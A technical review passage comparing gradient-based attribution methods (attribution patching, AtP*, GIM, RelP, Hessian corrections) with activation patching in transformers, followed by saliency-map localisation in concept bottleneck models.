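The worst disagreement in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. At four layers, the gradient predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while patching gave effects between −0.05 and −0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small. Leaving these instructions out raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25 but barely changed the ordinary correlation, so other instructions also contributed to the disagreement. The two models receive language through different kinds of attention, but they also differ in other ways, and Wulff and Cangelosi do not claim to have found the cause.

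The task seems to make a similar difference in image classifiers. In *LAYA*, Vessio (2025) built classifiers whose head reads a weighted mixture of all the hidden layers. For each image, he ranked the layers by gradient×activation, using absolute values, and compared this ranking with the loss of confidence when he hid one layer from the head.

| Images | Layers | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
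| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3 | 0.90 |
| Best Artworks (painting styles) | 12 | 0.42 |

With three layers, the correlation for any one image can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a high average is easy to get. On CIFAR-10, a single fixed ranking for all the images also scored 0.90, so gradient×activation could have reached that score without capturing anything specific to an image. On Fashion-MNIST, the fixed ranking scored 0.26, and the gradient did add information.

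The way the scores were measured partly explains the low figure for paintings. The classifier gave most of its weight to four of the twelve layers, so the order of the others may be largely noise. Using absolute values also gives a high score to a layer that lowers confidence, even though hiding that layer raises confidence. The top-ranked layer was usually a good choice. Hiding it reduced confidence by 0.57 on average, compared with 0.06 for a layer picked at random. Vessio hid each layer from the head but let later layers use it as before, so the test covers only a short stretch of the network.

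Results from a large language model show how much multiplying the gradient by the change in activation can help. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ranked all the attention heads and neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by several methods. They zeroed the components from highest-ranked to lowest, and in a second test restored them in the same order. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct answer's probability for factual prompts, in percent.

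| Ranking | Removing components (lower is better) | Restoring components (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| Plain gradient | 0.3 | 27.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| Size of attention heads' activations | 0.7 | 93.4 |

Removing components hardly distinguishes the methods because language models break easily, whereas restoring them shows clear differences. The plain gradient identifies components that the model cannot work without, but restoring those components recovers the answer no better than restoring components in a random order. Restoring the components identified by attribution patching works far better.

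Even so, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations, without any gradient, beat attribution patching. That ranking concentrates on heads, while attribution patching mixes them with hundreds of thousands of neurons, and this test may favor methods that get the heads working early.

### Redundant parts removed together

Redundancy can make both single removals and gradients misleading, as the earlier toy case showed. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers, each with 20 components, to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. Ye ranked the components by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, and compared this ranking with how much accuracy fell when a component's output alone was replaced with its average. The mean rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but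 only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten training runs.

A gradient with respect to weights measures how the loss would respond to a small change in the component's weights. Saliency maps use gradients with respect to activations, so these correlations do not transfer directly to hidden-layer maps. The removal experiments are still relevant because they concern the standard used to judge gradient scores, not the gradients themselves.

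In the sorting networks, the gradient gave high ranks to several attention heads in the second layer that did little harm when removed individually. Removing one overrated component at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together reduced it by 43.8 points. In one network, removing them one at a time slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

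The factor of 14 exaggerates the interaction because it compares the joint loss with the average single loss instead of the sum of the single losses. Ye counted 35 overrated heads across the ten networks. If joint removal covered three or four heads in each network, the single losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss was about four times that. This excess is still large and means that the heads were compensating for one another.

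Ye concludes that the gradient overvalues these components, but it could equally be that single removals undervalue them. In another comparison on the sorting task, removing the components that the gradient had most overrated lowered performance by 25.4 points, while removing those it had underrated lowered it by 13.9. The results varied widely between networks, but ranking the first group above the second was not obviously wrong. Part of the low correlation of 0.27 may therefore be due to flaws in using single removals as the standard.

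### Is patching a fair standard?

Activation patching measures exactly what the output would be if one component had a particular other value. Whether a gradient score should agree with this measurement depends first on the value chosen. In the example of the two cities, a component that detects a request for a country would have the same activation in both prompts. Its $\delta$ is zero, so patching and attribution patching both give it no effect, although setting its activation to zero might prevent the model from answering correctly.

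The gradient's accuracy also depends on what replaces the original activations. For attention heads in GPT-2 on the IOI task, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4.9% when the replacements were activations from other prompts and 13.2% when they were zeros. In Pythia-410M the order reversed, with 13.3% for other prompts and 9.4% for zeros.

The direction of the experiment also affects the result. Researchers can put an activation from the second run into the original run, which tests whether the component was necessary, or put an original activation into the second run, which tests whether it is sufficient. Take the redundant units in $\min(1, h_1+h_2)$. If both start at 1, replacing one with 0 leaves the output at 1. If both start at 0, restoring one to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. The first experiment makes both units look unimportant, while the second makes each look responsible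 for the whole effect.

Replacement can also put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Setting activations to zero can do this, and Jantsch and colleagues accept that zeros may distort their results. Averages may be just as artificial. Even an activation from a real prompt can combine unnaturally with the other activations, which still come from the first prompt. The later layers were not trained on such combinations, so their response may reveal little about how they normally work.

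A large effect does not always indicate importance either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines methods that learn which part of a layer's activations to copy between runs. Copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying all the activations. In one published experiment on sentiment, a single learned direction scored 109.8%, compared with exactly 100% for the whole state.

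They explain that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part contributes 3 and the rest contributes −2, copying the whole changes the output by 1, and copying only the first part changes it by 3. The second number is larger because the experiment left out the opposing contribution, so it does not show that the first part represents sentiment more cleanly. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the whole network's effect instead of producing ever larger effects.

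They recommend using the effect of copying the whole state as a reference, because copying involves no learning. Copying every position of a layer reproduces the full difference between two prompts of equal length, but copying one position may not. For example, two versions of a movie review differed in two words. Copying the state at either word in an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the other word still affected the answer.

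When a component changes, later components may compensate by restoring part of the original output, so patching measures only the effect that remains. Kramár and colleagues consider measuring only the direct effect on the output, which excludes compensation and takes little compute for every component. However, this effect is zero for any component that works only through others, including everything at earlier positions in the text. The gradient also includes compensation, since it adds up the indirect paths along with the direct one, but it captures only the adjustments that a very small change would trigger. The gradient and patching would therefore disagree if compensation started only after a large change. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest compensation as a reason for the negative effects they found in some late layers, but did not test it.

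Averaging over prompts can hide real effects too. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that responded only to one name. Such a component may be decisive for one sentence but have a small average effect, so a map that highlights it for that sentence would be correct.

A fair test of a saliency map should measure the effect that the map estimates. For gradient×activation, the matching test is to set units to zero, though this can produce unnatural activations. Attribution patching should be compared with a patching experiment that uses the same second prompt, metric and direction of replacement. For either kind of score, units should be changed in groups as well as singly, because redundant units may show no effect when changed alone.

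## Corrections to the gradient in transformers

Several methods are meant to improve on plain attribution patching without patching every component, but they estimate different quantities. Some estimate the effect of changing one component while the rest of the network responds normally. Others come closer to estimating the effect of changing many components together. A method that estimates one of these effects well can estimate the other badly.

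### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\* to find components that plain gradients miss. Its first change deals with saturated attention. When a query changes, AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the layers after them. If $s_k$ is the original weight on position $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{query}} = \sum_k \big(s_k^{\text{patched}}-s_k\big)\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_k}$$

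For a key, the sum also runs over all queries that use it. In the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, AtP\* would use the true fall in the weight instead of the gradient's much smaller estimate, so any remaining error would come from later in the network. Recomputing the weights for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation between paths. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In the earlier example, a component with a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9 got a plain estimate of 0.1 instead of 1. If the network has five layers and the indirect effect runs through one later layer, blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the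 component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other three gives 0.1. GradDrop's score is therefore 10.3/4, or about 2.6, which is too high but makes the component much more likely to reach the shortlist.

In Pythia-12B, recomputing attention accounted for most of the improvement on attention components, while GradDrop mainly recovered a few neurons with large effects that had been missed. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because averaging already reduces cancellation. GradDrop also takes absolute values, so its scores don't show whether a component supports or opposes the answer.

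Zhang and Wang found that AtP\* reduced the median error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons scored before their activation function. These figures are weak evidence about the original AtP\* because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of the method. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original blocks gradients one layer at a time.

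### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients can replace the single gradient with an average over the path between the two activations:

$$\hat\Delta_i = \delta_i^\top\int_0^1 \nabla_{a_i}M\,dt$$

The meaning of this score depends on what else changes along the path. In the per-component form, only component $i$ moves and the others start from their original values. With enough steps, the result equals the exact patching effect. This takes a lot of compute because every component needs its own path. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task.

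EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) interpolates all components at once, so ten steps take ten backward passes regardless of the number of components. A common version interpolates the input and computes the hidden activations from it, as conductance does.

The two forms score redundant units differently. In the earlier case of $\min(1,h_1+h_2)$, with both units falling from 1 to 0, the per-component form gives each unit 0, its exact effect when patched alone. If both units move together, the output starts to fall halfway along the path, and each unit scores −1/2. These EAP-IG scores add up to the joint effect, but they are wrong as estimates of each unit's effect when patched alone.

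Averaging along a path also does not address differences between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2026) examines the variance of EAP-IG. According to Zhang and Wang, it found that EAP-IG's results were unstable when the prompts or the method's settings changed. A circuit found using a single set of prompts may therefore depend partly on which prompts were chosen, even if each gradient estimate is accurate.

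### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor series to the gradient estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_aM\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

The Hessian-vector product (HVP) is $H\delta$. The extra backward pass used for the reliability score also computes it, so there is no need to build the full matrix $H$.

In the earlier example of $a^3$, the correction raises the estimate from 3 to 6, against a true change of 7. Splitting the move into two steps and correcting each one gives 6.75. The error falls from 1 to 1/4, consistent with the theoretical error bound, which shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

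The table gives the top-5 relative error for attention heads before and after correction.

| Model and task | Plain gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object identification | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, indirect object identification | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, completing a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object identification | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

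A single step made the estimate for Pythia-410M worse because the replacement changed the activations too much for a second-order estimate. A sigmoid shows how this can happen. If the match between a query and a key rises from −2 to 10, the attention weight rises by 0.88. The gradient predicts a rise of 1.26, and adding the second-order term increases the predicted rise to 7.02.

The small gain on factual prompts is harder to explain. Per-component integrated gradients did no better on the smaller models where Zhang and Wang could run it. In nine comparisons with equal compute, the five-step correction tied with ten-step integrated gradients in seven and did better in two.

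A one-step correction raised the rank of the GPT-2 head that detects repeated words from 27th to 12th, closer to its true rank of seventh. The correction reduced the median error by 56% to 67% for neurons scored before their activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons scored after it, where the gradient was already accurate.

The cost is less clear. Zhang and Wang describe correcting all the components together in two backward passes, which took 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 for the plain gradient. But a shared pass gives component $i$ the term

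$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top\sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$$

which includes its interactions with every other component that changes. If the output is $a_1a_2$ and both activations rise from 0 to 1, patching either one alone has no effect, yet the shared pass gives each a correction of 1/2. Correcting the isolated effects exactly takes a separate product for each component, which can be slower than patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, which a program can run in batches.

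### Learning the error from exact measurements

Since patching in batches is fast, Zhang and colleagues use a few exact measurements to correct the gradient scores of components they have not measured. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the errors of many components having the same sign on a given prompt. In the main experiments it measures 256 neurons per layer:

1. It sorts the neurons by the size of their gradient scores, divides them into eight equal groups and patches eight neurons from each.
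2. It takes the median error of these 64 neurons.
3. It spends the other 192 measurements on the remaining neurons with the largest scores.
4. It adds the median error to the score of every unmeasured neuron.

In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with patching the highest-scoring neurons for the same running time. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the error nearly doubled on indirect object identification.

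They also timed several alternatives on that task. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Gradient, then patching the highest-scoring neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP\*, then patching 256 neurons | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
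| Five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients (eight points) for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Patching all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

The Hessian correction and integrated gradients look weak here partly because they leave the other 14,080 neurons uncorrected. Even exact values for 256 neurons leave an error of 1.29%. Running time is the more serious problem, since both the five-step correction and integrated gradients took longer than patching every neuron in the layer.

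Guided-AP improves the scores' values more than their ranking. It adds the same amount to every unmeasured score, which does not change their order from most negative to most positive. Simply patching the highest-scoring neurons also already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts of the same task. On factual prompts, it reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but on indirect object identification it increased the error by 52% in one of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head on prompts where its gradient score was large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Such a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Where it did help, they project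 that it would have to be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning it required.

### Changing the backward rules

Other methods keep the cost of attribution patching and change how the gradient passes through particular layers. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation, the method that had mixed results in image networks. They avoid the z+ rule and use these rules instead:

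- In a normalisation layer, the backward pass treats the divisor as a constant.
- An activation function such as GELU multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, and the backward pass holds that factor constant.
- Where two signals that depend on the same input multiply each other, as in gated feedforward blocks, the backward pass halves the result.
- Linear layers keep the ordinary gradient.

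In the earlier RMSNorm example, with activations (1, 1), the first rule, which holds the divisor constant, is more accurate than the gradient for the first activation but less accurate for the second. Setting the first activation to zero lowers the output by 1, as the rule predicts, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.5. Setting the second activation to zero raises the output by 0.41 because the divisor shrinks. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.5, which is close, while the rule predicts no change.

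Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared gradient and RelP scores with exact patching on 100 prompts for indirect object identification. Each cell below gives the correlation with the exact effects, first for the gradient and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feedforward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
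| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Across eight models, RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons. These gains are large and require no extra passes, but they come from a single task, and a high correlation does not mean the scores are the right size. RelP's results were also much weaker on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so RelP's backward pass through the softmax was the same as the plain gradient's.

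Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, concentrate on the softmax. Suppose an attention head draws equally on two positions that hold the same information. Lowering the attention score of one position shifts weight to the other, so the output barely changes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. If $e_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ the derivative of the output $z$ with respect to that weight, then

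$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_j} = s_j\sum_{k\ne j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

When all the positions with large weights have the same $g$, the differences between them are zero and the gradient almost vanishes.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) flattens the softmax during the backward pass by dividing the attention scores by 2. Suppose the attention weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the output's derivatives with respect to them are 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first position's score is then 0.005. Flattening changes the weights to about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, which raises the gradient to 0.031. The third position, which carries different information, now has enough weight for the gradient to reflect what would be lost if attention moved there.

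GIM also treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant and halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient gives 360 because it adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key. Halving it gives the correct 180. But if a component feeds only the query, the plain gradient already gives 180, and halving it gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse in such cases.

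The flattened softmax is the new part of GIM, but it seems to contribute the least. When Edin and colleagues scored input words for a yes-or-no reading task with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the words in order of importance reduced the model's output by an average of 69%. The reduction was 68% without the softmax change and 36% with normal gradients through the normalisation layers.

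### Single heads and whole circuits

GIM finds circuits well but scores individual heads poorly. Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For the five most important heads of GPT-2 on indirect object identification, GIM's error was 54.7%, against 18.1% for the plain gradient. In their smaller test on Pythia-410M, GIM had a lower error than the plain gradient (2.6% against 4.4%). That test used the median over all heads, so GIM may help with typical heads but misjudge the few with large effects.

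Edin and colleagues built GIM for a different goal, which they tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released by Mueller and colleagues in 2025. The benchmark uses each method's scores to choose circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It replaces the activations on all the other edges with activations from another prompt, then measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains:

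$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every edge replaced. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size. The table combines CPR results from Edin and colleagues with Zhang and Wang's results for the Hessian correction. The two papers report nearly the same scores for the methods they both tested in these settings.

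| Source of the edge scores | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, input version | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Five-step Hessian correction | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

In Qwen2.5, exact patching produced worse circuits than GIM, even though GIM does poorly on single heads when judged against exact patching. On multiple-choice questions, exact patching did no better than the plain gradient. The Hessian correction, which is meant to approximate exact patching, also produced better circuits than exact patching in both Qwen2.5 settings. A closer approximation to exact patching therefore cannot be the whole reason for the better circuits.

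The benchmark changes everything outside the circuit at once. If two edges are redundant, exact patching correctly shows that neither matters alone, so a circuit based on those scores may omit both and fail to produce the answer. GIM gives both edges credit, which misstates their individual effects but keeps them in the circuit. Treating normalisation divisors as constant has a similar effect, because it leaves out how normalisation compensates for one missing component.

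CPR also rises when a circuit leaves out edges that work against the correct answer. The circuit can then favour that answer more strongly than the full model does, which is how scores exceed 1. GIM's score of 2.24 for GPT-2 means that its circuits favoured the correct answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full model did. GIM is therefore good at finding edges that support the answer, but those circuits do not closely reproduce the model's behaviour.

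A second measure, circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. GIM performed about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues object that CMD uses the edges with the largest absolute scores, so a method that correctly gives a harmful edge a large negative score has to include that edge, which may worsen its CMD. A saliency map should show harmful units as well as helpful ones, so a high CPR alone is not good evidence of faithfulness.

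### Redundant units

A perfect correction for every single unit would still miss joint effects. Consider the output $h_1+h_2-h_1h_2$, which is 1 if either unit is 1 and 0 if both are 0. When both units are 1, removing either changes nothing. The gradients are zero, and so are the second derivatives with respect to each unit alone. AtP\*, per-component integrated gradients and an isolated Hessian correction would all correctly give each unit a score of 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1. The missing effect comes from the mixed second derivative:

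$$\Delta_{12}=\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\delta_1^\top H_{12}\,\delta_2+\dots$$

Here $H_{12}$ is −1 and both changes are −1, so the last term shown is −1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove an additive rule for the parts of a state, but it holds only to first order, so it omits this term.

Trained models contain many such cases. Edin and colleagues looked for important attention weights shared between positions with similar effects on the output, and found 65 to 1,200 of them per input on average, depending on the model and the dataset. Changing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of changing each one separately.

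EAP-IG recovers the joint effect in the small example, giving each unit a score of −1/2. But it gives the same scores if the output is $(h_1+h_2)/2$, where the units are not redundant and removing either one lowers the output by half, so its scores cannot show whether one unit could replace the other. GIM assumes that all the interacting attention scores change together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive because a real change may affect only some of the scores.

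Only joint interventions can settle such cases. But Llama 3.1 8B has 523,776 pairs of attention heads, before counting larger groups or neurons, so researchers can test only the groups they already have reason to suspect.

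## Maps of intermediate outputs: concepts, encoders and policies

The maps discussed so far mostly start from a model's final output. Some systems also compute an intermediate output, such as a prediction that a bird has striped wings, and a user may want to know which part of the photograph led to it. The backward pass then starts at that value and runs only through the earlier layers. The later layers can influence the map only by having shaped the earlier weights during training.

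### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks of the form $f(g(x))$. The first part, $g$, predicts named concepts, such as "bone spurs", from the image. The second part, $f$, predicts the label, such as arthritis severity, from those concepts alone. A map for concept $k$ uses the derivative $\partial g_k/\partial x$, which does not involve $f$.

There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and $f$ to the true concepts. Sequential training uses the same $g$ but fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts. Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$. If $\theta$ is a weight in $g$ and $\hat c_k$ a predicted concept, the joint gradient is

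$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \sum_k\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \hat c_k}+\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{concept}}}{\partial \hat c_k}\right)\frac{\partial \hat c_k}{\partial\theta}$$

The first term in the brackets contains the derivatives of $f$, and independent training leaves it out. Comparing concept maps from independent and joint models therefore tests whether the later layers influence the maps through training.

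### Maps that miss the named part

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, made this comparison on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. The integrated gradients maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model. For "leg colour", the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) all failed to mark the legs. The maps for "bill shape" also missed the bill.

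Margeloiu and colleagues judged these maps by eye, using training images whose concepts both models predicted correctly. They did not measure localisation, so they could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of training.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues repeated the study with relevance propagation. They trained one independent, one sequential and two joint models on CUB. In all four, relevance generally spread over the whole bird, and the eyes often stood out regardless of the concept. The maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked alike. Their use of the z+ rule for the seven convolutional layers nearest the input may have contributed to this resemblance, because Sixt and colleagues found that this rule makes maps for different outputs converge.

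They also measured the distance from each map's highest point to the annotated body part, but only for the independent model. With relevance propagation, the average distance was about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. For comparison, a randomly chosen pixel in such an image is on average about 114 pixels from the centre. The average distance was about the same for the plain gradient and about a third larger for integrated gradients, so the z+ rule alone does not explain the poor localisation.

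### Leakage, correlated concepts or faulty maps

One possible explanation is leakage, in which a concept's value carries extra information about the label. Margeloiu and colleagues measured leakage on knee X-rays by training models with only one concept each. For one concept, the error in the predicted arthritis grade was 0.79 for the independent model and 0.80 for a model given the true concept, but 0.44 for the joint model. The joint model's value for that concept clearly carried information beyond the concept itself.

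Leakage cannot fully explain the misplaced maps, because the independent model's bird maps looked just as bad. Results from *CBM-Bench*, a later benchmark by Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), also support this conclusion. Models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts leaked almost nothing, while models that pass on graded values leaked more. But on CUB, the three yes-or-no models placed 34% to 38% of their positive Grad-CAM scores on the right body part, compared with 26% to 40% for the three graded models.

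Correlated concepts are a better explanation. Suppose yellow wings and yellow tails always occur together in the training images. Let $x_1$ be 1 when the wing is yellow and $x_2$ be 1 when the tail is yellow. A model can predict "yellow wing" perfectly with $x_1$, $x_2$ or $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The derivatives with respect to $(x_1, x_2)$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2) respectively, and the concept loss does not favor the first. A map that marks both wing and tail may therefore accurately describe a model that uses both.

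CUB is an extreme case because every bird of a species has the same concept labels, even if the photograph hides the relevant part. A model can get all 112 concepts right by recognising the species from any feature. This shortcut also works under independent training, which removes the label loss but keeps the same concept labels. The similar maps from independent and joint training therefore show that the failure does not require the label loss, but they do not show that the classification task has no influence on $g$.

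*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) tested how correlation between concepts affects saliency maps. It used images of three playing cards, in which each concept was a particular card. When the cards appeared in many combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about the third expected by chance. In another set of images, some cards always appeared together, such as the two, three and four of hearts. Concept accuracy was still 99.99%, but most maps no longer identified the right card.

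The architecture and the map method stayed the same, so the training data must account for the change. The card experiment also shows that relevance propagation can locate a concept when training favors using the right region. Furby and colleagues did not remove individual cards to check which ones the model's predictions depended on.

Their chest X-ray results were weaker. On average, even the best-localised concepts had just under 40% of their positive relevance inside radiologists' outlines. When every training image had one of a few fixed concept combinations, the maps for different concepts looked alike. Some concepts still scored higher on localisation than in the model trained on varied combinations, because a shared map can score well for a concept if it happens to cover that concept's region.

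A test that uses no maps also provides evidence that models rely on correlations between attributes. Alshami and colleagues took models trained on CUB and tested them on synthetic images of birds with one attribute replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, and stopped predicting the old one in 50% to 61%. This suggests that they had memorised which attributes go together in each species.

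Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept models. The choice of method matters. Alshami and colleagues ranked six models by localisation score with each of Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and input×gradient. Correlations between the rankings varied from 0.94 to −0.37, depending on the dataset and the pair of methods. However, on the dataset with the smallest object parts, input×gradient gave all six models scores between 4.8% and 5.9%, so their order there means little.

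### Localisation when training includes regions

A model by Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, removes one source of doubt about the maps. It scores each position $p$ of an image representation $F$ for concept $c$ and averages the results:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p\big(w_c^\top F(p)+b_c\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions, $w_c$ is the vector of the concept's weights and $b_c$ is a constant. The gradient at every position is $w_c/N$, so Grad-CAM shows the positive terms in the model's sum, excluding $b_c$.

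Trained with only concept and class labels, this model predicted the concepts of artificial birds with a mean average precision of 99.0%, but its maps hit the right part in only 33.2% of cases. Training it on outlines of the parts raised the hit rate to 99.6% and left the precision almost unchanged, at 99.4%. Across six datasets, training without the outlines lowered the hit rate by 35 to 81 percentage points. Accurate concept predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the right region of the image, even when the map is exact for the part of the model it explains.

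The hit rate is lenient because a map counts as a hit if a 90-pixel square around its peak touches the right region. The map also explains only the last step, from the representation to the prediction. The representation comes from a vision transformer, in which a background position may hold information gathered from the bird, so a peak on the background does not prove that the background pixels drove the prediction.

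Yan and colleagues also compared sequential and joint versions of an ordinary concept bottleneck, quantifying the comparison that the 2021 study made by eye. Sequential models have the same $g$ as independent ones.

| Dataset | Hit rate, sequential | Hit rate, joint | Concept precision, sequential | Concept precision, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | 52.0% | 45.1% | 57.9% | 46.2% |
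| Pascal-Part (object parts) | 55.7% | 59.5% | 84.0% | 72.3% |
| MonuMAI (monuments) | 64.5% | 49.5% | 56.9% | 50.7% |
| FunnyBirds (artificial birds) | 88.2% | 69.7% | 66.6% | 73.1% |
| CUB | 56.2% | 53.1% | 28.2% | 31.6% |
| CelebA (faces) | 85.9% | 86.4% | 69.9% | 69.1% |

Joint training gave lower hit rates on four of the six datasets. On PACO-LVIS and MonuMAI it also made the concept predictions worse, which could account for the poorer maps. That explanation does not fit FunnyBirds, where the joint model predicted concepts better but localised them much worse. Training with the label part can therefore change which image regions the concept maps highlight, even though the backward pass that computes the maps does not include it. The effect varied by dataset and was only three points on CUB, so the 2021 study could easily have missed it.

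A model with maps built into its architecture can still localise poorly. *SL-CBM* (2026) computes a spatial map for each concept as part of its prediction, but in Yan and colleagues' tests it had lower hit rates than both ordinary models on five of the six datasets.

A more direct test removes the concept's region from the image and measures how far the concept score falls, as *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) did. When Yan and colleagues ran such a test on their own model, removing the right region lowered the concept score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while removing other regions lowered it by at most 0.21. Hit rates were above 83% on every dataset, so a map can mark the right region even when the concept score depends only slightly on that region.

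### Concept directions in a hidden layer

Concept bottlenecks need concept labels during training. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for concepts in networks that never had such labels. To find "striped", they collect striped images and random ones, record a hidden layer's activations for both, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept is

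$$S = \nabla_h\, y^c\cdot v$$

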